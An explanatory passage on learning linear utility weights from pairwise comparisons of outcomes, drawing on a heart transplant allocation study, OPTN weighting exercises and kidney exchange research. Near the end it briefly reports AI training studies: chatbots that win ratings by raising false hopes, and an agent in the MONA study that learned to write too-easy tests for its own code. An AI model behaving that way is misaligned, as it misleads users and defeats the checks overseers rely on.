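# Learning a linear utility function from pairwise comparisons of outcomes: why outcomes rather than decisions, how answers narrow the weights, and what is proved about convergence

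## What does it mean to learn a utility function by comparing outcomes?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, usually so that another person or a computer program can act on their behalf. An analyst asks about simple choices and uses the answers to construct a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible result, with higher numbers for results the person likes better. The analyst then uses the function to score options the person has never looked at. Typical uses are buying a car and siting an airport, where the chooser has several aims and can often get more of one only by giving up some of another. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) traces the approach to work by Raiffa and Edwards in the 1960s, which founded the discipline of decision analysis.

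An algorithm that allocates scarce goods, such as donor hearts, needs a utility function because optimisation software can only maximise a quantity that is written as a formula. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US heart allocation system. They computed a utility function from each person's answers and used the average of these functions to design an allocation rule.

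### Decisions, policies and outcomes

Suppose a donor heart becomes available and two compatible adults are waiting. Patient A has urgency status 3 on a six-level scale, where 1 is the most urgent, and is 200 nautical miles from the donor. Patient B has status 1 and is 700 nautical miles away. If the algorithm gives the heart to A rather than B, that is a single decision.

A policy is the rule that produces all the decisions. The current US policy for adult hearts is a list of 68 priority tiers, each combining an urgency status, a category of blood match and a maximum distance. If both patients have a primary blood match, A falls into tier 5 (status 3, within 250 nautical miles) and B into tier 7 (status 1, within 1,000). Tier 5 comes before tier 7, so the heart goes to A, although B's case is more urgent. Within a tier, priority depends on waiting time.

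An outcome is what a policy brings about over time for the whole system. Zilberstein and colleagues replayed the real arrivals of donors and patients from April to December 2019 in a simulator. Under the present policy, 45.4% of waitlisted patients received a heart within a year of listing, and 87.3% of those who received none were alive a year after listing. A rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life raised the share receiving a heart to 47.8% and hardly changed the survival rate, but it lengthened the average journey of a donor heart from 610 to 745 miles. Each of these figures summarizes the results of a great many choices between patients, so none of them can be assigned to the single choice between A and B.

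Decision theorists have long held that preferences over acts come from preferences over their consequences. Abdellaoui and Gonzales retell an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook has broken five eggs for an omelette and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. The cook weighs a bigger omelette against five wasted eggs. Breaking the egg is the decision and the omelette is the outcome. The cook decides only once and so needs no policy, whereas an allocation algorithm acts only through a policy.

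### Attributes, profiles and weights

An outcome such as "the state of heart transplantation this year" is too large to compare with another until someone breaks it into measurable parts, called attributes. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK Government Analysis Function, defines an attribute as a criterion with a scale of measurement, and gives every criterion a range of interest, from the lowest value worth considering to the highest. According to the guide, the aims behind the attributes should describe what people need rather than how to get it. A training centre's aim should therefore be "maximise training capacity" rather than "maximise the number of trainers", because hiring trainers is only one of several ways to raise capacity.

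Zilberstein and colleagues settled on six attributes with the help of clinical experts:

- average life-years gained per donor heart;
- one-year survival among waitlisted patients who receive no transplant;
- the share of waitlisted patients who receive a transplant within a year;
- the transplant rate of patients from economically distressed communities;
- the transplant rate of patients who are hard to match for biological reasons;
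- the average distance that a heart travels.

Distance is the only attribute where less is better, so the researchers reversed its sign. They then scaled every attribute so that 0 is the worst value in its range and 1 is the best. Life-years, for instance, range from 5 to 22, so a gain of 13.5 years becomes 0.5.

An outcome profile is the resulting list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), where d is the number of attributes. A linear utility multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

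u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_d) has no negative entries. Linear utility is the simplest kind of additive utility. In his lecture slides *Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier (2011) scores a car by giving each attribute its own table of values (350 horsepower scores 1.0, 280 scores 0.7, 150 scores 0), then weighting the values and adding them. A linear utility replaces each table with a straight line, so going from 5 life-years to 6 counts exactly as much as going from 21 to 22. Whether people's preferences are linear is an empirical question.

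In a smaller case that is easier to follow by hand, a cardiologist cares about three attributes: life-years gained, waitlist survival, and access for disadvantaged patients, measured by their transplant rate. Her true weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. She could not state these weights, but they determine every choice she makes between two profiles. The table gives the ranges, her weights and two profiles, with the scaled values in brackets.

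| Attribute | Range | True weight | Profile X | Profile Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 5 to 22 years | 0.60 | 15.2 years (0.6) | 11.8 years (0.4) |
| Waitlist survival | 50% to 100% | 0.25 | 70% (0.4) | 90% (0.8) |
| Access for disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.15 | 50% (0.5) | 50% (0.5) |

Profile X scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.535, and profile Y scores 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.515, so she slightly prefers X.

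### Why the size of the weight vector is arbitrary

Doubling all three weights, to 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, changes the scores to 1.07 and 1.03, so X is still ahead. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the order of the profiles stays the same. Analysts therefore can't distinguish the two weight vectors, however many comparisons they collect. Only the ratios between weights reflect the cardiologist's preferences, and analysts have to fix the overall size by convention.

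Two conventions are in common use. One makes the weights sum to 1, which lets a reader treat them as shares, and the cardiologist's weights already have this form. The other makes the Euclidean length of the vector equal to 1, meaning that the squares of the weights sum to 1. To convert from the first to the second, divide by the length:

√(0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = √0.445 ≈ 0.667

(0.6, 0.25, 0.15) / 0.667 ≈ (0.899, 0.375, 0.225)

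Dividing the new weights by their sum, about 1.499, restores the original weights. Zilberstein and colleagues use both forms, because one part of their algorithm works with weights that sum to 1 and the other with weights of length 1.

### Why a weight needs a range

The weight of 0.25 is the value to her of moving waitlist survival from the bottom of its range to the top. A different range would give a different weight, so 0.25 by itself doesn't measure how much she cares about waitlist survival.

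Suppose that the designers of the questionnaire had first measured survival on a scale from 0% to 100%, and later decided that nobody needed to consider rates below 50%. A rate of 70% counts as 0.70 on the old scale and as 0.40 on the new one. In general,

old value = 0.5 + 0.5 × new value

so an old weight w contributes a constant 0.5w, plus 0.5w times the new value. The constant is the same for every profile and cancels in any comparison. What remains is a weight half as large. On the old scale the cardiologist's weights were 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. Halving the middle one gives 0.48, 0.20 and 0.12, which sum to 0.80, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Her preferences have not changed at all. On either scale, she would trade one extra life-year for about seven percentage points of survival.

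If the designers narrow the range but forget to adjust the weights, profile X scores 0.508 and profile Y scores 0.572, so the software picks Y, the profile she likes less.

Under this requirement, which decision analysts call the range sensitivity principle, an attribute's weight should be proportional to its range. The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of choosing a family car. If all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them, even though a buyer would rightly call it highly important.

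### The pairwise query, and why not simply ask for the weights

A pairwise query shows a person two outcome profiles, x and y, and asks which is better. There are three possible answers. If the person answers without error, each one corresponds to a statement about the true weights:

- "x is better" means w·(x − y) > 0;
- "y is better" means w·(x − y) < 0;
- "too close to call" means w·(x − y) = 0.

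All three can come from nearly the same question. The cardiologist prefers X to Y when both have access at 50%. Raise access in Y to 58% and the two profiles tie exactly, at 0.535. Raise it to 68% and she prefers Y, by 0.560 to 0.535. (A real person will also answer "too close to call" when the gap is merely small.)

The heart study shows outcomes in ordinary units, not as scaled numbers. In one sample question, the first option gives 9.7 life-years per heart and 53.5% waitlist survival, with 2,324 yearly deaths shown underneath. The second gives 10.4 life-years per heart and 67.4% waitlist survival, with 1,632 yearly deaths. The second option is better on these measures, but its transplant rate for patients from distressed communities is 57.2%, compared with 62.6% for the first. The profiles are hypothetical and don't have to be achievable under any policy available today.

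One objection to asking the cardiologist for her three weights directly, though it would be much quicker, is that people cannot give such numbers precisely. In the standard gamble, the classical procedure that Boutilier describes, a person has to name the exact probability at which a gamble between the best and worst options becomes as attractive as getting a given option for certain. Boutilier considers this level of precision unreasonable to demand. In a comparison, the cardiologist only has to say which of two outcomes she prefers, and her answer still gives a linear constraint on the weights.

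The dependence on ranges raises a more serious objection, because people who state weights directly tend to say how important an attribute is and take too little account of its range. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods. Direct importance ratings did not respond to the range at all. Trade-off judgements responded, but less than the theory requires, and so did swing weights, for which people judge the step from worst to best on each attribute. Participants in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also adjusted too little, though the error was smaller when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when people gave ratios directly. According to *The Benefits of Global Scaling in Multicriteria Decision Analysis*, every published study has found that people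 adjust too little. On an index where 1 stands for full adjustment, people often score well below 0.30.

In a pairwise query, the person sees actual years and percentages and never has to give a weight. The software does the conversion using the known ranges. This removes the step where direct ratings go wrong. However, the experiments above did not test this exact kind of pairwise query, and the trade-off judgements most similar to it were still imperfect.

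The two styles of question can also give very different weights for the same people. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, patients with diabetes assessed seven attributes of glucose monitors. When they gave swing weights, every attribute received between 12% and 17% of the total, close to the 14% that an even split would give. When they chose between whole devices, the most important attribute counted 14.9 times as much as the least important. Cost and precision came first and second both when patients chose between devices and when they allotted points. Patients are unlikely to care almost equally about every attribute, so the nearly equal weights look like an artefact of the method. But choices may exaggerate the differences. In the 1995 experiments, trade-off judgements put more weight on the leading attribute than either of the other methods did, which the paper treats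 as a bias. Comparisons are probably still better for this purpose, although they are not neutral.

### The task

Each comparison reveals very little about the weights. The cardiologist's preference for X over Y is compatible with many weight vectors besides her own. The task is therefore to choose questions that lead, in as few queries as possible, to an estimate ŵ within a distance ε of the true weights w*. Distance is Euclidean distance between normalised vectors, and ε is the accuracy that the designer sets in advance.

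The choice of normalisation affects whether an estimate passes. In the heart study, ε is 0.05. If a method estimated the cardiologist's weights as 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, the estimate would be about 0.037 from the truth with weights that sum to 1, and would pass. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the distance would be 0.051, and the estimate would narrowly fail. An error of ε in one form can grow to as much as ε√d in the other, where d is the number of attributes. For six attributes, that is a factor of about 2.4. Zilberstein and colleagues state their target for vectors of length 1.

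A designer choosing among five fixed policies could stop much earlier, as soon as one was certain to be the best. Zilberstein and colleagues want the weights themselves because the set of achievable outcomes changes with the supply of donors, the patients on the list and clinical practice. An accurate weight vector remains usable after such changes, as long as people's values stay the same. Small errors in the weights matter mainly when the options are close. With the estimate above, profile X still scores higher than profile Y, but by 0.006 instead of the true 0.020.

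## Why ask about outcomes rather than about the algorithm's decisions?

The participants in the heart study compared yearly results for a whole allocation system. Officials and researchers who wanted organ allocation to reflect people's values have mostly asked about decisions instead. Some showed people two patients and asked who should get the organ. Others asked which patient features should count for more when an algorithm ranks the waiting list.

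### Rating the features of patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. In 2018 its board decided to replace tier lists, like the one now in use for hearts, with a points system called continuous distribution. OPTN (2020), a report on lungs, explains that tiers create hard boundaries between types of patient, such as those inside and outside a circle around the donor hospital. Under a points system, each candidate gets a composite allocation score, and the organ is offered first to the one with the highest score.

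A committee building such a score needs a weight for every feature. It gets part of its evidence from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Participants see the features two at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. In the pancreas exercise, the scale ran from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance (OPTN, 2022).

Suppose someone rates medical urgency as twice as important as being a child, being a child as four times as important as being close to the donor hospital, and urgency as eight times as important as being close. These ratings are consistent because 2 × 4 = 8, so the weights must be in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, or 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077 when scaled to sum to 1. Real ratings are seldom this consistent, so the software looks for the weights that come closest to matching all of them.

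The heart exercise ran on the OPTN website from January to March 2024, and Messick (2024) reports the results in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*. Participants said which of two factors was more important in prioritising a candidate, "if all else is considered equal". The seven factors make 21 possible pairs. The OPTN received 702 responses, 396 of them from professionals at transplant hospitals. The table gives the weights for these professionals and for patients and caregivers.

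| Factor | Patients and caregivers (138) | Hospital professionals (396) |
|---|---|---|
| A highly medically urgent candidate | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| A pediatric candidate | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| A prior living donor | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| A biologically difficult to match candidate | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| A candidate with good post-transplant outcomes | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| A candidate who has waited a long time | 5.0% | 4.7% |
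| A very nearby candidate | 3.6% | 2.9% |

All five groups of participants ranked the factors in this order. In the liver exercise, by contrast, patients and caregivers had different priorities from the professionals.

To see what the weights become, take the two patients from earlier, A at status 3 and 200 nautical miles away, and B at status 1 and 700 miles away. The committee needs a rating scale that turns each feature into a number between 0 and 1. Say that A and B rate 0.4 and 1.0 on urgency, and 0.8 and 0.3 on nearness. (These ratings are invented.) If everything else is equal and the score uses the hospital professionals' weights unchanged, then

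A: 0.372 × 0.4 + 0.029 × 0.8 = 0.172

B: 0.372 × 1.0 + 0.029 × 0.3 = 0.381

and the heart goes to B, whereas the present tiers send it to A.

Outcomes do enter the process, but only after the participants have answered. The heart committee planned to use the participants' weights as just one input to the policy. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would then run an optimisation, and a national registry of transplant recipients would simulate the candidate policies. For lungs, UNOS, the OPTN's contractor, also applied what it calls revealed preference analysis to data from thousands of past match runs, to find out which priorities the old policy implied. Alcorn, in a conference abstract about the AHP exercises, reports early modelling in which the new policies cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third.

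Lungs have had a composite score since March 2023, but hearts still do not. According to the minutes of a heart committee meeting in July (OPTN, 2025), the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency in charge, had paused the heart project "until further notice". Members objected to the abrupt halt and the likely loss of years of work. The main reason for the pause, according to the September minutes (OPTN, 2025), was concern about allocation out of sequence, which means offering an organ to someone lower on the list before those above have had their turn. By December the committee was planning a project on exceptions to the status rules instead (OPTN, 2025). Zilberstein and colleagues describe continuous distribution as under consideration for hearts, which overstates the project's status because the agency had paused it.

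### Choosing between two patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. The exchange looks for swaps in which the donor from one pair gives a kidney to the patient from another. Several sets of swaps may tie for the largest number of transplants, and then somebody has to decide which patients don't receive a kidney.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public to make that choice. They began by asking 100 people to name four features that a kidney policy morally should take into account and four that it should not. Age came first, followed by health habits and general health. They then asked another 289 people to imagine having one kidney to give to one of two fictional patients. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old,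 had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These features combine into eight profiles, and each participant chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the patient with the opposite features won 6.4%. In between, a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank did better (56.1%) than a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer (43.5%). The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which profile i beats profile j with probability

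p_i / (p_i + p_j)

where p_i and p_j are the scores of the two profiles. The top profile received a score of 1 and the next one 0.236, so the model predicts that a participant will choose the first over the second about 81% of the time.

As Freedman and colleagues recognized, a score four times as high shows that people very reliably choose one patient over another, but it does not follow that saving that patient is four times as important. The researchers had not asked participants whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. In simulations, replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the matches.

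*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to choices of this type with people's answers. Over 14 choices, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority. For the eight models in that comparison, the share was between 0.2% and 6.2%. The models also hardly ever chose to flip a coin, an option people used fairly often. Further training on 3,960 human decisions raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%, about what a simple decision tree achieved on the same data.

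It is natural to ask people about decisions if the goal is to imitate their choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. They list the benefits that supporters expect from automating moral judgements, including greater efficiency and scale, and some relief from the limits of human cognition. But a system that copies people's choices also copies any mistakes about consequences that led to those choices.

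### Means and ends

One reason to ask people about outcomes is that they can choose the goal and leave the means to a program. In Dickerson and Sandholm's *FutureMatch* (2015), a system for kidney exchange, experts choose a high-level objective, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. The program then learns the means from data on all live-donor kidney transplants in the US since 1987. For example, it estimates how useful a patient-donor pair would be if it stayed in the pool for a later match. In the researchers' experience, finding good means is a task that "humans handle poorly". This is plausible, at least for members of the public. Dickerson (2018), in lecture slides on matching markets, lists whether a better match will arrive in the future as a source of uncertainty, and they can hardly know that.

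*FutureMatch* also gives some idea of how much the means matter. Even with an objective that gave up some efficiency to enforce equity, the system did better on efficiency than the usual short-sighted matching that aimed only at efficiency. In that exchange, short-sighted matching reduced efficiency more than the equity objective did. Dickerson and Sandholm applied the distinction between means and ends only to optimisation. Zilberstein and colleagues extend it to the questionnaire, where they argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve and software should work out which decisions achieve it.

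Decision analysts already had a test for telling the two apart. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Ralph Keeney recommends asking why an objective matters until the answer is that it simply does. A short distance between hospitals matters because a heart deteriorates outside the body and because transport costs money. The heart's condition matters because a recipient lives longer with a heart in good condition, and most people would say that living longer simply matters.

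The 2024 heart exercise shows what can go wrong when a question is about a means. The committee had included "a very nearby candidate" as a stand-in for efficient placement and was surprised that participants gave it so little weight. Members suggested that it might need a higher weight to have any effect, and asked the public to explain its reasoning. Nearness also came last in the kidney exercise (OPTN, 2022). The answers fit two explanations equally well. Participants may care little about efficiency, or they may care about it but think that living near a donor is a poor reason to save one person rather than another.

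However, the heart study asked about average distance as an outcome and also found that it had the smallest weight, so perhaps people really don't mind how far a heart travels. Distance fails Keeney's test there too, so at least one of the study's six attributes is a means rather than an end. A participant who compares 805 miles with 854 still has to guess how the difference affects patients.

### When a belief looks like a value

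A small calculation shows how a guess about consequences distorts an answer. A respondent cares about life-years gained, with weight 0.6, and waitlist survival, with weight 0.4. The question is whether hearts should go to the sickest patients first. On the 0-to-1 scales, the rule would in fact lower life-years by 0.2 and raise waitlist survival by 0.1. With the earlier ranges, that is 3.4 fewer life-years per heart and five percentage points more survival. The effect on utility is

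0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.08

By her own values, the respondent should reject the rule. But she believes that it would lower life-years by only 0.05 and raise survival by 0.2. On those beliefs

0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.05

and she answers that the sickest should come first.

Suppose an analyst has an accurate simulator and takes the answer as evidence about her weights. The analyst reasons that if she favours the rule, −0.2w₁ + 0.1w₂ must be positive, where w₁ is the weight on life-years and w₂ the weight on survival. So w₂ must be more than twice w₁, and w₁ must be below one third. The true value of w₁ is 0.6, so a single sincere answer has led the analyst to permanently exclude the correct weights.

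If the analyst knew her beliefs, the condition would be −0.05w₁ + 0.2w₂ > 0, which only requires w₁ to be below 0.8, and the true weights would pass. But the analyst usually doesn't know her beliefs. A second person with perfectly accurate beliefs, who weights life-years at 0.3 and survival at 0.7, would also favour the rule, by 0.01, and so would give the same answer despite having different weights.

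Surveying more people does not fix this. Averaging may reduce the error if people's mistaken beliefs differ in direction. But it seems quite possible that most people overestimate how many lives a sickest-first rule saves, because the rule is so intuitive. A larger survey would then only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

An outcome question shows the respondent the consequences. When she declines to give up 3.4 life-years per heart for five more points of survival, the analyst learns something true about her weights. The analyst still has to forecast what the rule would do, but that is now a separate task that can use data.

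The kidney studies contain signs of such hidden forecasts. Dickerson and colleagues found that people preferred patients with more dependents, and suggest that participants may have been thinking about what a transplant would do for the family. If so, their choices reflect both how much they value children's welfare and how much they expect a parent's transplant to improve it. The researchers did not test this interpretation.

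In Freedman and colleagues' study, the consequences of participants' answers also depended on facts that were not in any of the questions. When the simulated exchange used the scores to break ties, it matched the most preferred profile nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of this effect was on pairs whose combination of blood types is hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, while other pairs' chances barely changed, whatever their profile. A participant who chose the younger patient whenever the ages differed had no way to foresee that these choices would mainly affect patients who already had the poorest chances.

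### A score is not an objective

Even when people's beliefs are accurate, their answers about decisions produce the wrong kind of formula for optimisation. The composite score ranks candidates for one organ. If a designer used it as an objective, by looking for the policy with the highest total score across everyone who receives a heart, hospitals could raise the total by letting patients deteriorate to status 1 before transplanting them, because urgency carries the largest weight. The total would rise even though more patients would die waiting, whereas a utility over outcomes falls when more patients die.

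This is probably why the heart committee wanted an optimisation step after its exercise. Messick describes that step as a way to optimise specific outcomes. Somebody must then choose the outcomes and decide how much each is worth, which the exercise did not cover.

The weight on urgency also only makes sense as long as a status means what it meant when people gave their answers, and that meaning can change. At the July 2025 meeting, the heart committee saw data showing that over 60% of adult status 1 assignments, and over half of those at status 2, rested on exceptions to the normal criteria, with large differences between hospitals. The network was also about to change the rules on which mechanical devices qualify a patient for status 2. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*,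 point out that hospitals have switched to newer heart pumps while the incentive to game the system has stayed the same. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Less than three years after the lung score came into use, patient groups were writing to the authorities about planned changes to it. Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the changes had no date, so patients could not tell how their scores and places on the list would be affected. Weights on outcomes should last longer, because the value of an extra year of life, or of one fewer death, depends much less on pumps and status rules.

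### Does the level of the question change the answer?

If this reasoning is right, people asked about decisions should reveal different priorities from people asked about outcomes. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Redelmeier and Tversky (1990), in *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, gave doctors short clinical cases in two versions, one about a single patient and the other about a group of patients with the same condition. Doctors were more willing to order an additional test of doubtful benefit for the single patient than to recommend it for the group. In general, they gave more weight to personal concerns for an individual and more to overall effectiveness for a group.

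This supports the prediction, but it poses a problem for the argument from means and ends. The medical facts were the same in both versions, so mistaken beliefs about consequences don't obviously explain the difference. The doctors seem to have applied different values. Asking about outcomes therefore removes bad forecasts but also moves people towards the group perspective. Zilberstein and colleagues can reply that a policy does govern a group, so the group perspective is appropriate. That won't convince someone who thinks a doctor owes something special to the patient in the room, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

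More recent work on chatbots addresses the belief problem more directly. Developers commonly train a chatbot on ratings that people give right after reading its advice, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot can then get a good rating by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated what would happen after the user acted on the advice, and collected the rating only after the user had seen the simulated consequences. In one setting, a shopping assistant advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, and the customer learns whether the product has it before rating the advice. Assistants trained on these later ratings served people's real goals better than those trained on immediate ones, including in an experiment with human participants. The comparison covers advice to one person, so it isn't direct evidence of how people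 trade off the interests of many. But it does show that judgements made before the consequences are visible can be a poor guide to what people want.

For allocation, a direct test would put both kinds of question to comparable people and check which answers predict the policy they endorse after seeing its results. No such experiment seems to have been published. In the heart study, all 26 participants compared outcomes, and none were asked about decisions. Zilberstein and colleagues write that their results justify asking about long-run goals, but a study without a comparison group cannot show that one kind of question works better than the other. Their optimised policy scores well on the utility function they elicited, but it would do so whether or not outcome questions capture people's values better than decision questions.

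The closest available comparison is an unplanned one between two studies. In the OPTN exercise, a candidate's good post-transplant outcomes got between 5.6% and 6.7% of the weight, depending on the group. In the heart study, life-years gained per heart got 37%, more than any other attribute. The gap is large and in the direction one would expect from Redelmeier and Tversky, with more weight on effectiveness when the question is about a group.

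However, the two studies differ in too many ways for the gap to prove anything. Most of the OPTN's respondents worked in transplantation, whereas the heart study recruited from academic communities. Life-years gained compares a transplant with staying on the list, so it includes the benefit of rescuing urgent patients, which the OPTN listed separately. The heart study's participants could not favour children or earlier donors, who received more than a third of the weight in the OPTN exercise. Finally, AHP respondents state importance directly, and people who do this tend to neglect the range of an attribute, a flaw unrelated to the difference between decisions and outcomes.

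### Objections

People care about how an organ is allocated as well as about the results. In the OPTN exercise, prior living donors received 14.1% of the weight overall. Committee members attributed this partly to patients and caregivers, who would want donation encouraged and rewarded. None of the heart study's six attributes covers gratitude for a past gift. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' first survey readily named features that a policy should never use, and most did not accept race as a ground for priority. People who hold such a view would presumably not give it up for a slightly better survival rate. The heart project itself stalled over complaints about patients being passed over in the queue, which is at least partly an issue of procedure.

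Defenders of outcome questions can answer that procedural demands belong in the constraints. The software would search only among policies that ignore race and treat like cases alike, and use the utility function to choose among them. This works for absolute prohibitions, but less well where people would accept some unfairness for a large enough benefit. A designer who wants to know how many life-years people would give up to respect waiting time has to ask about the rule as well as its results, but outcome questions in their present form ask only about results.

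Averages can also conceal who loses. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary algorithm and the one that used the public's scores both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The two would look identical in a profile that listed only the total match rate, although one of them gave older heavy drinkers with cancer roughly half the chance that the most favoured group had. Someone who chooses between two patients at least sees that one of them loses out.

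The heart study deals with this by including separate transplant rates for patients from distressed communities and for those who are hard to match. Designers can add more groups, but they have to think of them beforehand, and each one lengthens the profile participants must read and adds a weight to estimate. Participants can't see a loss that falls on a group nobody listed, which is an example of the general problem of attributes left out of the utility.

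Another worry is that outcome questions only move the forecast from the respondent to a simulator, which may also be wrong. Suppose the simulator makes the same mistake as the respondent in the example above. It predicts a gain of 0.05 from treating the sickest first, the optimiser adopts the rule, and the true result is a loss of 0.08. Knowing the respondent's weights exactly would not have prevented this. Such mistakes are likely where behaviour changes in response to the policy. Replaying past arrivals of patients and donors does not show how hospitals would treat or list their patients under a new rule. The five researchers who wrote the heart study argue in their paper on incentives that policy optimisation should take such responses into account.

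Still, a mistake in a model is easier to repair than one in a survey answer. Analysts can compare the simulator's predictions with what happens, correct the simulator, and rerun the optimisation with the same weights. They can't correct a respondent's mistaken belief about what a decision will lead to if they never recorded that belief. The advantage does depend on the simulator predicting outcomes better than the respondent, which isn't certain when the respondent is an experienced transplant surgeon who may know things that are not in the data. Analysts could also ask the surgeon for forecasts, as long as they keep those questions separate from the ones about values.

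The most serious difficulty is that a system that optimises outcomes may find means that nobody would approve of. A hospital could improve the survival rate of its waiting list by refusing to list the patients most likely to die. Some AI safety researchers have responded to this kind of risk by judging actions instead. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied agents that learn to cheat over several steps. One agent wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, where reward for the final result also reinforces the earlier steps, it learned to write tests that were too easy. Under their method, an overseer judges each step by how useful it looks at the time, and later results do not affect the reward for that step. The agent then has no incentive to set up a trick that only helps it later.

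The drawback is that an agent trained this way can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. The overseer has to forecast what each action will lead to, the same kind of private forecast that caused the trouble in the sickest-first example. *RLHS* recommends asking for human judgement after the consequences, whereas *MONA* recommends asking before them. Which is safer depends on whether people's forecasts or the outcome measures are less reliable.

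In organ allocation, the algorithm offers few opportunities for cheating, because it only decides who gets the next offer and the designers can inspect the rule before anyone uses it. Hospitals have many more opportunities to cheat, so a committee could optimise outcomes but would still need to audit how hospitals list and treat their patients.

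## How does each answer shrink the set of possible weights, and how is the next question chosen?

Each answer to a pairwise query is consistent with some weight vectors and contradicts others. The program running the questionnaire removes the contradicted vectors and builds the next question based on the shape of the remaining set.

### What one answer removes

The cardiologist preferred profile X = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) to profile Y = (0.4, 0.8, 0.5), so her weights must satisfy w·(X − Y) ≥ 0. Since X − Y = (0.2, −0.4, 0), this means 0.2w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 0, or w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Life-years therefore have at least twice the weight of waitlist survival. Her true weights, 0.6 and 0.25, satisfy this condition.

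With three attributes, the whole process can be drawn on paper. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the possible weight vectors form an equilateral triangle. One attribute has all the weight at each corner, and the three weights are equal at the center. The boundary w₁ = 2w₂ is a straight line from the access corner to the point (2/3, 1/3, 0) on the opposite side, a third of the way from the life-years corner to the survival corner. One third of the triangle lies on the life-years side of this line and two thirds on the other, and the cardiologist's preference for X rules out the larger part.

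A second answer adds another line, and the weight space is then the region on the correct side of both. This region is always a convex polygon, because cutting a convex shape with a straight line leaves two convex shapes. With six attributes, the triangle becomes a five-dimensional shape and the lines become hyperplanes, but the algebra stays the same.

After an answer of "too close to call", Zilberstein and colleagues keep only the weights in a narrow band on either side of the line. For other answers, they relax the constraint slightly to w·(x − y) ≥ −δ, with δ = 0.01, to allow for small mistakes. The calculations below use δ = 0.

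### Why the boundary should pass near the middle

Suppose every point of the triangle is equally likely to be the true weight vector. The chance of each answer is then equal to the share of the triangle on its side of the line. With shares of 1/3 and 2/3, the expected share that survives is

(1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9

or about 56%. An even split leaves 50%, which is the minimum. A line that slices off a sliver of 5% leaves 90.5% on average, because the respondent will almost always give the answer that removes only the sliver.

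*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a later paper from the same line of research, points out that methods of this type implicitly assume a uniform prior, meaning that all weights are equally likely. An analyst who already knew that most cardiologists put life-years first would do better to split the probability evenly instead of the area.

The designer ultimately cares about the estimate's error, which depends on the diameter of the weight space (the largest distance between two of its points) rather than its area. A long thin region can have a tiny area and a large diameter. Cutting it lengthwise halves the area but leaves two strips that are just as long. The boundary therefore has to pass near the middle and run across the longest axis.

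### Which middle?

The middle of a lopsided region can reasonably be defined in several ways. For example, if an answer establishes that w₁ ≥ w₂, half of the triangle remains, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three definitions of the middle give quite different points in this half.

| Middle | Position | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | (0.500, 0.167, 0.333) | Average position of all remaining points |
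| Analytic centre | (0.592, 0.158, 0.250) | Product of the slacks to all constraints |
| Centre of the smallest enclosing ball | (0.500, 0, 0.500) | Largest possible distance to the true weights |

The centre of gravity has the best guarantee about volume. In 1960 the mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Whatever the respondent answers, then, at most about 63% survives. In low dimensions the limit is tighter. If n is the dimension of the body, the surviving share is at most

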